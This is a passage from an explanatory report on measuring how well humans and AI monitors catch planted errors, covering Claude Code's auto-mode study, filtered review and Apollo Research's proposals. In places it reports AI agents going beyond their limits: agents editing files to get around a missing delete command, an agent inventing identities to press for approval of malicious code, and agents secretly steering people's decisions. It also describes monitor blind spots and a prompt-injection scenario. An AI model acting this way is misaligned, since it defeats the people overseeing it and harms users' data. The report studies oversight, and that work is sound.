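An overall detection rate depends on which errors the office plants. In the ordinary-work test described earlier, caseworkers caught 50% of the misplaced commas, 10% of the protected-address errors and 5% of the outdated rent limits. If the office plants equal numbers of each, the overall rate is about 22%. If eight out of ten planted errors are misplaced commas and the rest are split equally between the other two types, the rate rises to about 42% without caseworkers getting better at finding any type of error.

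The office should therefore report each type separately. To support a claim that the detection rate is above 90% for all three types, it needs to plant 29 errors of each, or 87 in total. If it plants 29 mixed errors and only three concern protected addresses, catching all three is still compatible with a detection rate as low as 37% for that type.

A single summary figure should take into account how often each type occurs and how much harm it does. Gaube and colleagues define effective oversight by how far it reduces both the likelihood and the severity of harm. Suppose the AI system makes 100 errors in 10,000 drafts:

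| Error | Real errors | Applicant's monthly loss per error | Caught | Total monthly loss that gets through |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misplaced comma | 10 | €700 | 50% | €3,500 |
| Protected address | 5 | €700 | 10% | €3,150 |
| Last year's rent limit | 85 | €30 | 5% | about €2,420 |

Caseworkers catch about 10% of these errors but prevent about 30% of the resulting financial loss. The protected-address errors make up 5% of all errors but cause over a third of the remaining loss. If caseworkers caught 90% of them, as they did with the full file and unlimited time, applicants would lose €2,800 less each month.

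Money is a crude measure of harm. A family that receives nothing for a month may lose its home, which is worse than 23 households each losing €30. The office has to choose its own weights, and should do so before it sees the results, or it may be tempted to choose weights that make the team look good.

For some outputs, people must first agree on what counts as an error. Langer, Baum and Schlicker include unfair outputs among the errors that an overseer should detect, and note that this requires choosing a standard of fairness. Suppose the AI system asks applicants with foreign birth certificates for an extra document. If the office plants such a draft and a caseworker approves it, the office can't count the approval as a miss until it has decided whether the request is unfair.

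### Estimating how many real errors remain

The number of real errors in the table was an assumption. Planted errors can help to estimate it, using a method that Harlan Mills of IBM described in 1972 for computer programs. According to *Software Quality*, one member of a test team inserts a known number of faults, and the others then find as many faults as they can. If they find the same share of the real faults as of the planted ones, then

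`real errors in all = real errors found × planted errors / planted errors found`

Suppose the office plants 50 errors, and the caseworkers catch 10 of them and 6 real errors. They found a fifth of the planted errors, so the 6 real ones are probably about a fifth of all the real errors. That makes about 30 real errors, with 24 still in the approved drafts.

Somebody has to confirm that the six were really errors. If two turn out to be false alarms, the estimate falls from 30 to 20. The estimate is also rough because the numbers are small. Catching ten of the 50 planted errors is compatible with a detection rate from 11% to 33%, which would put the total between about 18 and 53. The true range is wider because chance also affects how many real errors the caseworkers caught.

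The method also assumes that planted and real errors are equally hard to find. The estimate changes a great deal if they aren't:

| Planted errors compared with real ones | Share of real errors found | Real errors in all | Still undiscovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half as easy to find | 40% | 15 | 9 |
| Equally easy | 20% | 30 | 24 |
| Twice as easy | 10% | 60 | 54 |

More data reduces the role of luck, but the estimate will still be too low if planted errors are easier to find than real ones. In an exercise from *Fault Seeding and Mutation Adequacy*, testers find 73 of 100 planted faults and 219 real ones. The formula gives an estimate of 300 real faults in all, so 81 remain. But if the planted faults were twice as easy to find as the real ones, there would be 600 real faults, and 381 would remain. If planted errors in office work are also easier to find, as projected threats were at the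 airport, the formula will underestimate how many errors remain in the approved drafts.

Engineers who test inspections with artificial cracks have the same problem. AFGROW warns that notches cut with electric sparks are poor substitutes for real fatigue cracks in one common kind of surface inspection, though they may be the only choice for some flaws below the surface. NASA's engineers use a *transfer function*, which relates the signal from an artificial flaw to that from a natural flaw of the same size.

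The office could make a similar comparison by planting copies of real errors from past files, under new names, and seeing whether caseworkers catch them as often as the invented ones. It should not take all of the real errors from complaints, because caseworkers have already missed those once, so they are probably harder than average to catch. A better source is a random sample of drafts that experienced staff checked thoroughly before any caseworker saw them.

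Even when planted errors closely match real ones, they don't measure how well reviewers catch types of error that the office didn't plant. For example, caseworkers who can't open the population register may find almost none of the real protected-address errors, and an estimate based on misplaced commas would leave most of those errors out. Comparing what two reviewers find independently requires no planted errors, but it can't reveal errors that neither reviewer is able to see.

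### What a score supports

The office might then be able to write: "In October, twelve caseworkers who each reviewed about 40 drafts a day caught 144 of 240 planted errors of four types (60%, with a 95% interval of 54% to 66%) and wrongly rejected 5% of sound drafts." It should also give the catch rate for each type. This result describes those types of error, that workload and that month. The office could say "Our caseworkers catch 60% of the AI system's mistakes" only if the planted errors resemble the real ones in type, frequency and difficulty.

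Gaube and colleagues write that error detection depends on how detectable the errors are, how capable the overseer is and how well the available interventions work. The score may no longer hold if any of these change. A new version of the AI system may make subtler mistakes, experienced caseworkers may retire, or a new screen layout could affect how many errors people catch. In two online experiments, *Humans supervising Artificial intelligence* (2023) found that the design of the information affected how well people detected errors in data that an AI system had extracted from documents. In the heart-sound trial by Schlicker and colleagues, accuracy fell within a single session as the AI system got worse, so a test on the first ten sounds would have poorly predicted accuracy at the end of the session.

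Langer and colleagues' paper on testing for compliance leaves open whether every system update or change of personnel should trigger a new test. A full test after every small update would be impractical, but the office can keep planting some errors each month to watch for changes. With 240 a month across the team, it would probably notice within a month if the team's detection rate fell from 60% to 45%. Noticing the same fall in one caseworker, with 20 a month, would take much longer. The office would need almost nine months of results from before the fall and as many from after it to have an 80% chance of noticing, the same chance it used for comparing two caseworkers.

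## What planted errors show about people who approve AI actions and documents

In 2026 Anthropic used a planted error to test people supervising its coding agent, Claude Code, which writes software and runs commands on the user's computer. By default, the agent used to ask for permission before most commands and file changes. Developers could face dozens or hundreds of these requests a day, and Anthropic was considering letting an automated check answer them instead.

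### One dangerous command per session

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment in which Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. They worked in an environment built for the study, not on their own projects. Partway through each session, the text of one permission request changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text on the screen changed, so approving it did no damage.

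The testers refused the command 143 times (13.6%, with a 95% interval of about 11.6% to 15.8%). The automated check, called *auto mode*, judged the same commands and blocked 937 (89%). It blocked 800 commands that testers approved, while testers refused only six that it would have allowed.

Testers who saw the dangerous command early in a session refused it about 17% of the time, while those who saw it after 50 or more earlier requests refused it about 5% of the time. Fatigue or habit may well explain the difference. But each tester saw only one planted command, so the comparison is between different people, and those who got through 50 requests may have been the ones who clicked fastest from the start.

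Because each tester saw only one planted command, the 13.6% rate could mean that every tester had about a one-in-seven chance of noticing, or that one tester in seven reads every command and the rest read none. In the second case, an employer should find out who the careful testers are and what they do differently. Anthropic would have needed several planted commands per tester to distinguish the two. It also does not report how many different commands it used, so the result may reflect only a handful of them.

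Deleting every file in a throwaway environment is harmless, so a tester who thought about it might approve a command they would refuse at work. Knowing they were watched could have made testers more careful, or made them hurry if they thought the study measured how much code they produced. The net effect is hard to guess, but even if people at work were three times as careful as these testers, they would miss about 59% of such commands.

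Anthropic reports no false-alarm rate for the testers, but they probably refused harmless commands less often than dangerous ones, of which they refused 13.6%. In ordinary use, Claude Code users refuse only 3% of permission requests. Most of these refusals must concern harmless commands, often perhaps because the user wanted the job done another way. If users refused only dangerous commands and caught 13.6% of them, 22% of all commands would have to be dangerous, which is hard to believe. If the testers also refused about 3% of harmless commands, their sensitivity *d'* would be about 0.8 and their criterion *c* about 1.5, meaning that they could tell dangerous commands from harmless ones to some extent but were very reluctant to refuse anything. This estimate is rough because it combines two groups of people.

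Anthropic also had an interest in the result. It built the automated check, paid for the study and wanted to remove the prompts, partly because users of auto mode at its business customers complete about 25% more code changes. The check works from a list of dangerous kinds of action that Anthropic wrote. If the planted commands came from a similar list, that could have inflated the 89%, but it would not explain why people approved commands that were clearly dangerous. Somebody else could fairly easily repeat the experiment, with several commands per person and a count of false alarms.

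### Why users reject plans but approve commands

Claude Code can also show the user a plan before it starts a task. Users approve 97% of requests to run a command or make a change, but they reject 39% of plans, according to Anthropic.

These two figures are not detection rates, because plans may be wrong more often. Someone who asks for a login page also has preferences that the agent can't know, and rejecting the first plan is a normal way to explain them. But few people would reject two plans in five without reading them, so users evidently don't approve whatever appears on the screen. How carefully they review probably depends a great deal on the kind of decision.

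Users can judge a plan by comparing it with what they already know they want, but to judge a command they have to work out what it will do. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) finds that plans and previews of file changes give users the most information, while the most common requests show a single line of code and give the least. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of `python3 setup.py`, which looks routine but runs a script that could contain anything and that the request does not show. The paper examined 290 reports of problems with agents and users' files, and found that user review played a part in 105 of them. In 80 of these, the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31, the request gave too little information about what the command would do, with some reports in both groups.

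Refusing a plan is also more useful than refusing a command. The user can say what should change, and the next plan will probably be better, whereas refusing a command holds up a task already under way. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), Salerno, Gao and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 about such requests. They recommend that tools let users say whether they are refusing one action or ruling out a whole approach. They also warn against treating repeated approvals as a stable preference, since the user may be tired of being asked.

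Anthropic reports that 62% of users have at some point switched off approval requests or clicked "don't ask again" for some kind of command, and that a quarter of interactive sessions start with no requests.

*From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Even among those who said they carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without a close look. Developers who knew of security incidents or worrying practices did this more often than those who didn't, perhaps because they use agents more. Still, knowing about the danger did not make them check every request. Reviewing the code can't make up for unchecked approvals, because a command that deletes data or reads a password may leave no trace in the code.

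If unclear requests are part of the problem, people should do better when the request states the consequences in plain language. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested 113 people from outside the software industry as they supervised a simulated assistant through a day of email, travel and shopping. Of the assistant's 18 actions, 11 were necessary for the tasks and seven went beyond them, such as reading private messages or buying a $25 airport lounge pass.

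The 34 participants who had to decide on every action blocked 59.6% of the unauthorised ones and allowed 94.1% of the necessary ones. These rates give a false-alarm rate of 5.9%, a *d'* of about 1.8 and a *c* of about 0.7. The participants could tell the two kinds of action apart better than Anthropic's testers apparently could, and they were more willing to refuse. Like the testers, they had nothing at stake, so the lack of stakes alone probably doesn't explain the 13.6%.

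There were other differences besides plain language. More than a third of the actions in Yan's study were unauthorised, so participants soon had reason to be suspicious. They also spent only about two and a half minutes on their decisions. Some approvals may have been sensible. Thirty of the 34 participants let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight, which nobody had asked it to do but few people would mind, while only seven let it post publicly that they were travelling.

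Yan's results also suggest that people don't choose better just because they are asked less often. A second group of 35 participants first set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action, such as spending money, and mostly chose "ask". They then received 10.9 requests on average instead of 18, but approved 67% of the unauthorised actions they were asked about, compared with 40% in the group that decided everything. The groups did not see exactly the same requests, and Yan added some participants to the second group without random assignment. Perhaps the people who set rules felt that the rules already protected them.

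### How often the automated check misses

Anthropic made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on its individual and team plans from 14 August 2026, and in October it announced the same for most of its other Claude apps. In auto mode, an AI model reads the user's messages and the agent's proposed command, then decides whether to block the command. The model does not see the agent's explanations, so the agent can't use them to get a command approved.

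Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports an earlier test. The check wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions. It missed 17% of 52 real cases in which the agent had gone further than the user wanted. With so few cases, the true figure could be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the check correctly classed the action as dangerous but wrongly classed it as approved by the user. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) has not agreed to let the agent overwrite the project's history. Anthropic called the check "not a drop-in replacement for careful human review on high-stakes infrastructure".

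Anthropic still recommends that people review important changes to live systems themselves. This advice is reasonable if people actually review them. In the experiment, testers refused only six of the 116 dangerous commands that the check allowed.

*Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) independently tested the check in April, before Anthropic strengthened it, using 128 tasks with clear goals but unclear limits, such as how much the agent could delete. Auto mode missed 81% of the actions that went too far. One reason is that it lets agents edit files inside the project without a check, and these edits made up 36.8% of the actions that changed anything. When the usual delete command was unavailable, agents often got the same result by editing a file.

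The check also did badly on the 160 actions it examined. It blocked 29.7% of the excessive ones and 31.9% of the acceptable ones, which is no better than blocking at random. Ji and colleagues deliberately chose difficult cases and say that their results do not contradict Anthropic's figures for ordinary use. They did not test people on the same tasks, and people might find unclear limits just as hard. But their results show how much the 89% depends on the planted commands being clearly dangerous.

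Later tests were more favourable. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, inserted artificial attacks into records of real coding sessions. The check missed 12% of them at first and 7% after Anthropic improved it. Another company, Trajectory Labs, tried to hijack the agent with instructions hidden in web pages and other material, and all 720 attempts against three Claude models failed. This is little evidence of how well the check works, because fewer than one attempt in a thousand succeeded against Anthropic's latest models even without it.

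Anthropic also looked at real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. An AI model judged that 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval contained serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those with auto mode. Users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work. For example, if people prefer manual approval when they work on live databases, more of the accidents in manual-approval sessions will be serious.

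The software developer Simon Willison accepts that constant requests wear people out and that the check is better than asking them every time. But in a post also titled *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, Willison (2026) points out that 11% of the dangerous commands would still get through, and he wants more independent evidence. He imagines a software package whose instructions tell the agent to download some files with a helper program before running the tests. The command looks ordinary, but the helper program steals the user's data. Willison can't see how any version of auto mode would stop this. A person who sees only the command would also have difficulty catching it.

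### Planted defects in AI-written code

People who review finished code have more information than people who approve a single command. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people six short programming tasks each, with an AI agent to write the code. The agent's code was correct in two tasks. In another two, it contained an error that made the automatic tests fail, and in the remaining two it contained a *silent defect*, an error that the tests did not catch. The instructions said that the tests covered only basic functions. Participants could read the requirements and the code, run it on their own examples, and take as long as they liked.

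They corrected 28 of 71 silent defects, or 39%. Dissanayake and colleagues traced how far each attempt got:

| What the participant did | Cases out of 71 |
|---|---|
| Checked something beyond the compulsory tests | 65 |
| Checked a risk that followed from the requirements | 40 |
| Produced evidence that exposed the defect | 35 |
| Recognised the defect | 30 |
| Corrected it | 26 |

Participants corrected two more defects by other routes. The biggest drop came between the first two rows. Nearly everybody checked something, but many ran the supplied example again or asked the agent to check its own work. In one task, the program had to add up a customer's charges, and the agent's code ignored refunds, which the supplied example didn't show. Someone who entered a charge and an equal refund would have seen a nonzero balance instead of zero. Five participants produced evidence like this in their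 tasks but did not realise what it meant.

Participants were no less confident when they were wrong. In 34 of the 43 cases where a defect remained, they rated their confidence that the code met all the requirements at four or five out of five. They spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they dealt with the defect and 5.8 minutes on the others, though some of the extra time must have gone into correcting it.

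Feedback may have helped participants correct more errors. They corrected 28% of the silent defects in the first three tasks, then learned how their solutions had done, and corrected 51% in the tasks that followed. One participant said that seeing the results made them suspect a trap. An organisation that gives feedback on planted errors might see a similar rise, but Dissanayake and colleagues had no comparison group without feedback, so practice may explain part of the improvement.

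A visible failure seemed to make people careful only briefly. Participants corrected 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after a task with failed tests, but one of 11 when a correct task came in between. The second figure comes from only six people, so this is weak evidence.

The 39% also applies only to these defects. Participants corrected 75% of the defects in the refund task and 8% in the hardest task. Self-described beginners corrected 17%, and advanced programmers 57%. Frequent use of AI agents made no difference. The tasks were short and had no consequences, and one participant said they did not seem worth much effort.

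Reviewers can also stop serious harm in real projects. In July 2026, the maintainer of an open-source project refused malicious code from an AI agent that had invented identities to press for approval, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *Incident Report* (2026).

### Planted errors in scientific papers and medical notes

Medical journals planted errors in manuscripts to test their reviewers long before AI systems wrote documents. These reviewers are experts who have the whole manuscript and can usually take days to read it, so one might expect them to catch far more errors than someone clicking through permission requests.

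In 1998 Fiona Godlee and colleagues published a trial run at the medical journal *BMJ*. They took a paper the journal had accepted, inserted eight weaknesses and sent it to 420 reviewers. The 221 who returned a report commented on an average of two of the eight. Some reviewers had to sign their reports and others stayed anonymous, but signing had no significant effect on how many weaknesses they found.

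Sara Schroter and colleagues (2008) ran a larger trial at the same journal, described in *What errors do peer reviewers detect*. They randomly assigned 607 reviewers to a training course, a self-teaching package or no training. Each reviewer was to receive the same three papers during the study, and each paper contained nine major and five minor planted errors. According to *Keep calm and carry on*, between 418 and 522 people reviewed each paper, and they found an average of 2.58 to 3.0 of the nine major errors (about 29% to 33%).

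Training helped a little at first. Both trained groups found significantly more major errors than the untrained group, but the advantage was gone six months later, according to a summary by ASAPbio, an organisation that promotes changes in scientific publishing. Trained reviewers also became more likely to recommend rejection. Because all three test papers were flawed, the trial can't show whether they had become better at seeing errors or just more willing to object.

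A reviewer who finds three of nine errors may still have done the job, since a few major errors are reason enough to reject a paper. If a reviewer had a 29% chance of noticing each of the nine independently, the chance of noticing at least one would be about 95%. A paper with a single major error would get past the same reviewer 71% of the time. Many AI outputs are more like the paper with a single error. The only mistake in Keller's loan application is a misread bonus, so if Keller misses it, nothing else will arouse suspicion.

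Reviewers of medical notes have done much better with errors that arose naturally. In *For the record*, human review reduced clinically significant errors in notes made by speech recognition from 63.6% to 7.8%. Speech recognition often produces a word that makes no sense in context, which is easier to notice than a plausible wrong number. A doctor who dictated the note also knows what it should say. Checking still takes time, and in a simulation clinicians spent an average of 4.5 minutes editing each AI-written draft.

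## When several people or an AI system check the same work

If Keller misses 40% of the misread payslips, the bank can add a second reviewer. Suppose Novak checks every application after Keller and also misses 40%, and either of them can stop a loan. The number of errors that get through depends on whether Keller and Novak miss the same ones, so the two approvals now logged for each loan may not be twice the evidence.

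### How much a second reviewer adds

If their misses are independent, Novak misses 40% of the errors that Keller missed, so 16% of all errors get past both. If they always miss the same errors, 40% still get through and Novak adds nothing. Most pairs of reviewers probably fall somewhere in between. The *correlation* between their misses, written ρ, is 0 if the misses are independent and 1 if they are identical. When each reviewer misses a share *m* of the errors,

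`share missed by both = m² + ρ·m·(1 − m)`

With *m* at 40% and a correlation of 0.5, this gives 16% plus 12%, or 28%. Novak still catches 60% of all errors, but only 30% of the ones Keller missed.

A second reviewer also adds false alarms. If each reviewer wrongly rejects 2% of sound applications, and they mostly reject different ones, the bank turns away almost 4%.

### Why reviewers miss the same errors

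Reviewers who work from the same screen lack the same information. Suppose a quarter of the misread bonuses are in payslips that no loan officer can open, and Keller and Novak each miss a fifth of the rest. Each then misses 40% of the misread bonuses. Both miss the inaccessible quarter and another 3%, which again makes 28%, even if they never speak to each other and both work carefully. A third loan officer would lower the figure only to 25.6%, and adding more could never bring it below 25%.

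The bank would do better with a clerk who can open those payslips. If the clerk checked nothing else and caught 80% of the errors there, the clerk would catch only 20% of all errors, a third as many as Novak. But Keller and the clerk together would miss 20% of all errors, compared with 28% for Keller and Novak.

Shared training has a similar effect. If two caseworkers at the benefits office learned last year's rent limit, both will approve a draft that uses it, even with the full file in front of them.

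Reviewers may also rely on each other's signatures. If Novak sees that Keller has approved an application, Novak may not read it closely. Suppose Novak approves half of the applications that Keller approved without reading them, and checks the rest properly. Even if their misses are otherwise independent, Novak then catches only 30% of Keller's misses, and again 28% of all errors get through. Keller may also check less carefully, knowing that Novak comes next. If Keller's own detection rate drops from 60% to 40%, together they miss 42% of the errors, slightly more than Keller used to miss alone.

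The bank can reduce this reliance by hiding Keller's decision from Novak. The EU AI Act's requirement that two people "separately" verify a biometric match has a similar purpose, but separate judgments don't help with errors that neither person can see.

Running the same AI system several times is an even weaker form of second opinion. *Beyond accuracy*, Yorke's study of questions to UK prime ministers, tested eight versions of a setup that used one AI model. Each version disagreed with the human coders on about 30% of the questions. If those disagreements were independent, all eight versions would disagree with the coders on the same question less than once in 15,000 questions. Instead, all eight gave the same label, different from the coders' label, on 191 of 1,199 questions. Keeping only the questions on which all eight versions agreed raised the default version's accuracy from 69.6% to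 just 79.0%. The coders may have been wrong on some of the 191, since a question can fit more than one topic. Models from different developers might share fewer errors, but Yorke tested only one model.

### Estimating what both reviewers missed

Two reviewers' findings can also provide an estimate of how many errors neither found. Suppose two caseworkers independently check the same batch of drafts. One finds 20 errors and the other finds 15, with 5 in common. The second caseworker found 5 of the first one's 20, or a quarter. If that caseworker found a quarter of all the errors, then the 15 are a quarter of about 60:

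`errors in all = found by first × found by second / found by both`

Together the two reviewers found 30 different errors, so about 30 remain. Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake in the same way, by marking some, releasing them and counting how many fish in the next catch are marked. Somebody has to confirm that the errors are real and that both reviewers found the same ones. The estimate is rough when the overlap is small. With three errors in common instead of five, the estimated total would be 100 instead of 60.

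Correlated misses make the estimate too low. Suppose there are 100 misread payslips, and Keller and Novak each find 60. If their misses were independent, they would have about 36 in common, and the formula would correctly give 100. With a correlation of 0.5, they have 48 in common, and the formula gives 75. Together they have found 72 different errors, so the bank would conclude that three remain when 28 do. In the example of the inaccessible payslips, the estimate includes the 75 errors that a loan officer could have found and leaves out the other 25.

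The estimate can also be too high. If one caseworker concentrates on wages and the other on addresses, they will find few of the same errors, however thorough they are. But when two people do the same job with the same documents, it is safer to treat the estimate as a minimum.

### A person and an automated check together

The coding-agent experiment in the previous section allows a test of this formula, because every planted command was dangerous and the true total is therefore known. Anthropic reports how many commands the testers refused, how many the automated check blocked, and how many only one of them stopped. The other numbers follow by subtraction:

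| | Check blocked it | Check allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The check alone stopped 89.0% of the commands. Stopping every command that either the tester or the check rejected would have caught 943, or 89.6%, so the tester added 0.6 percentage points.

From the overlap, the formula estimates 143 × 937 / 137, or about 978 dangerous commands. That would leave 35 that neither the testers nor the check stopped, but the real number was 110. The correlation between their misses was only about 0.09, so even a weak correlation can badly distort the estimate of how many both missed. Testers refused 14.6% of the commands that the check blocked, and the formula assumes they refused the same share of those it allowed. Since only six of the commands testers refused had been allowed by the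 check, it would have allowed about 41 in total. It actually allowed 116, and testers refused just 5.2% of them. Some dangerous commands may have been hard for both the testers and the check to detect.

The person added so little mainly because the testers caught so few commands at all. If their misses had been independent of the check's, they would have stopped about 16 of the 116, still adding only 1.5 percentage points. A person who independently caught 60% would have added 6.6 points.

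The testers and the automated check judged the commands separately. In practice, the combination could do worse, because someone who knows that a check has already cleared a command may look at it less carefully. People might add more where the check is weaker, and Ji and colleagues found that it was weaker when the limits of a task were unclear. But people would still have to notice what the check missed.

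### When people see only what a monitor passes on

A company whose agents take millions of actions can't have a person look at each one, but it can use *filtered review*, in which an AI monitor reads everything and people see only what it passes on. Claude Code's auto mode does this to some extent, because it goes back to asking the user for approval after blocking three actions in a row or twenty in a session.

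One advantage of filtering is that the reviewer finds flaws more often, and so is less likely to lose concentration. Suppose 1% of items are flawed, and a monitor flags 90% of the flawed items and 2% of the sound ones. Almost a third of the flagged items are then flawed.

But people can't catch what the monitor doesn't pass on. If action depends on a person confirming the flag, the stages multiply:

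`end-to-end detection = share flagged × share of those read × share recognised`

*End-to-end detection* is the share of flaws that all the layers of checking catch together. If a monitor flags 89% of flaws, and people read every flag and recognise 60% of the real problems among them, the company catches 53%, less than either would catch alone. If people and the monitor each checked everything and either could stop an action, they would catch about 96%, assuming that their misses were independent.

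When AI monitors check work first, the share that people read can be tiny. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) collects what AI developers have disclosed about how they oversee the agents they use internally. On Anthropic's most-used internal platform, AI monitors flag roughly 100,000 transcripts of agents' work a week, and people read about 50 of these, or one in 2,000. Since the monitors flag only one or two transcripts in every thousand, people read at most about one in a million of all transcripts. OpenAI's disclosures imply that between one in 100,000 and one in 10,000 of its internal coding sessions go to further review.

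Other AI systems filter and summarise the flags before people read any transcripts, so the small share does not prove that the review is bad. If 20 of the 100,000 flags concerned serious problems, a perfect filter would pass all 20 to people and leave room for 30 false alarms. A filter that chose at random would pass along a serious one about every two years. The result depends heavily on a filtering step that most readers of a review record would never see.

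No published test shows how well the last steps work. Anthropic says it has not extensively evaluated the summaries or the human review, according to Pistillo and colleagues, and OpenAI lists reliability standards for its human reviewers as future work. Both companies have let outsiders test their automated checks. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) also covers safeguards other than transcript review, including reviews of code changes, restricted environments for agents, and classifiers that block actions.

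The monitors may also become less effective. In *Handoff*, Pistillo and colleagues warn that monitors may share blind spots with the agents they watch, so both would tend to miss the same errors. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening. People who read only the flags would have no direct way to notice that the monitors were missing more.

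### Two measures that Apollo Research proposes

Pistillo and colleagues work at Apollo Research, the safety company that tested auto mode. They propose several measures that AI companies could report, two of which use planted errors:

| Measure | What a company would plant | What it would count |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws that pass every layer | Flaws such as a hidden backdoor in a code change, spread across all agent activity | The share that neither monitors nor people identify |
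| Flawed proposals that people override | Bad proposals from AI agents for decisions reserved for people, such as a large training run | The share that people override |

The share of flaws that pass every layer is one minus the end-to-end detection rate. It includes flaws missed because of gaps between the layers, such as a platform that nobody monitors. A company could have an excellent monitor and careful readers and still miss many flaws because the filter between them discards valid flags.

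But this measure would show very little about the human reviewers, even though Pistillo and colleagues want it to focus on them. Suppose Anthropic planted 1,000 flaws and its monitors flagged 890. If the later filter treated these like any other flags, the reviewers would read fewer than one of them on average. A better filter would pass on more, but the company would still need to report each layer separately and place some flaws directly in the reviewers' queue. With one planted flaw a week among the 50 transcripts, collecting the 29 catches needed to support a claim of more than 90% detection would take 29 weeks.

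The company would also have to test whether people catch flaws that the monitor misses. If reviewers read only the transcripts that the monitor flags, they will catch none of these flaws because they never see them. They could also read a random sample of unflagged transcripts, but a sample of 50 out of at least 50 million would almost never include a rare problem. A more practical test is to give reviewers transcripts with planted flaws, bypassing the monitor, and see whether they recognise the flaws.

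Pistillo and colleagues acknowledge that such tests probably overstate real detection, because people and AI models behave differently when they suspect a test. Planted flaws may also be easier to recognise than sabotage by an agent that is trying to hide it. A company that chooses the planted flaws itself has a reason to choose easy ones, so outsiders should choose at least some of them. Anthropic says in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* that it plans to embed independent evaluators with access comparable to that of its own risk assessment teams. These evaluators would be well placed to choose flaws.

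A detection rate also doesn't measure delay. In one incident, OpenAI's monitor flagged an agent's behaviour within 15 minutes and a person started reviewing it three minutes later, but the run continued for another 2.5 hours. A test that counted only detection would record this as a success. *Handoff* therefore also proposes measuring the time from an agent's action to the repair. If an incident produced 5,000 flags and people kept reading 50 a week, reading them all would take almost two years. People would presumably work faster in an emergency, though perhaps less carefully.

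The measure of flawed proposals addresses a different worry, that people formally decide but just ratify what an AI agent recommends. Pistillo and colleagues cite a trial by Anthropic researchers in which agents had secret instructions to favour one option, and people chose that option 86% of the time. How alarming this is depends on how often people would have chosen the same option without the agent.

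Planting flawed proposals is difficult because few people make these decisions, and they make them rarely. A company that approves ten large training runs a year can't plant 29 bad proposals among them without taking up most of its managers' time, and the managers would soon learn to expect tests. It could run a separate exercise with invented proposals, but that would show what managers can do when they know it's a test. People may also disagree about which proposals are flawed, since calling a training run risky is partly a matter of judgment. As in the other tests, the company would also have to count false alarms, which here are sound proposals that managers turned down.

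Apollo has a commercial interest in the subject. In January, Apollo Research (2026) announced a product team that would start with tools for monitoring AI agents, and evidence that human reviewers miss a lot could help sell those tools. But the proposed test would also expose failures in monitors, and a company could run it without buying anything from Apollo.

### AI overseers that read the worker's account

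When one AI model checks another's work, it often receives the other model's account of what it did, much as Novak saw Keller's signature. In *Beyond Accuracy*, the September 2026 study of five AI overseers described earlier, such accounts led some models to reject correct work. One might instead have expected a confident account to make the overseer miss errors, as in Novak's case.

The study used 19 tasks, each with a correct restaurant recommendation and one that broke a single requirement, such as the budget. Some recommendations came alone, and others came with a short or detailed account of how the AI assistant had supposedly checked them. The most elaborate account also claimed that the assistant had re-examined one requirement. When the recommendation was wrong, this was the requirement the restaurant failed, so the claim was false. The overseers caught every planted error even with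 this false assurance. They also named the right requirement in 98% of all catches, so they weren't catching errors just by rejecting everything.

The shift in criterion described earlier varied greatly between models. When the customer reviews did not identify the restaurant, the most elaborate account raised the false-alarm rate of Alibaba's Qwen3-Next from 58% to 96%. The rates for two Anthropic models rose much less, from 22% to 30% and from 26% to 37%.

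Labelling each review with its restaurant was an easy fix for part of the problem. In about 60% of the false alarms with unlabelled reviews, the overseer's stated reason was that it could not tell which restaurant a review described. Labels eliminated this reason and cut Qwen3-Next's false-alarm rate with the most elaborate account from 96% to 65%. But even with labels, three of the five models rejected more correct work as the accounts became more detailed. They sometimes treated a requirement as broken because no review confirmed that the restaurant met it.

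These overseers were always given the evidence, whereas Lijo's AI reviewer had to look it up and often didn't. The study also had no human overseers, who might become more trusting when given a detailed account.

In a filtered review, extra false alarms take up the time of the people who read the flags. A company might try to pass on only the overseer's most confident rejections. That could help with Google's Gemma 3, whose average confidence was 15.7 points lower (out of 100) when it wrongly rejected a recommendation than when it correctly accepted one. It would probably help less with Qwen3-Next, for which the difference was half a point.

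## What a more informative record would contain, and who would resist it

If Keller's bank ran tests with planted errors, it would soon know how often its loan officers catch a misread payslip. But anyone who later looked up case 48213 would still find only a line recording m.keller's approval. The bank could store more about each decision and link that record to the latest test results for people who do the same work.

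### A fuller record of one approval

Several proposals would record more than a name, a time and a decision. *Agentic process evidence* (2026) quotes a standard from the security organisation OWASP that requires logs of security-critical actions by AI systems to also include the action's parameters. *The Agent Operating System (AOS)* (2026), a design for systems of AI agents, adds the approver's authority, the information they saw and any changes they made. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) adds a reason code and any later correction.

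Janssen (2026) points out in *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings* that a person could have stopped an error only if they had the authority to intervene and enough time to use it. An ordinary log contains neither fact, so a more informative record would add both. Janssen claims only that these facts are necessary. A record that includes them may still be incomplete or false.

The bank also has to record some facts at the time of the review. In *Human Oversight Is Not the Same as Human Approval*, a June 2026 discussion on a forum hosted by the European Commission, commenter Royce Priem argues that nobody can reconstruct afterwards what a reviewer saw or whether they could still intervene.

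For Keller's approval, the bank now stores this:

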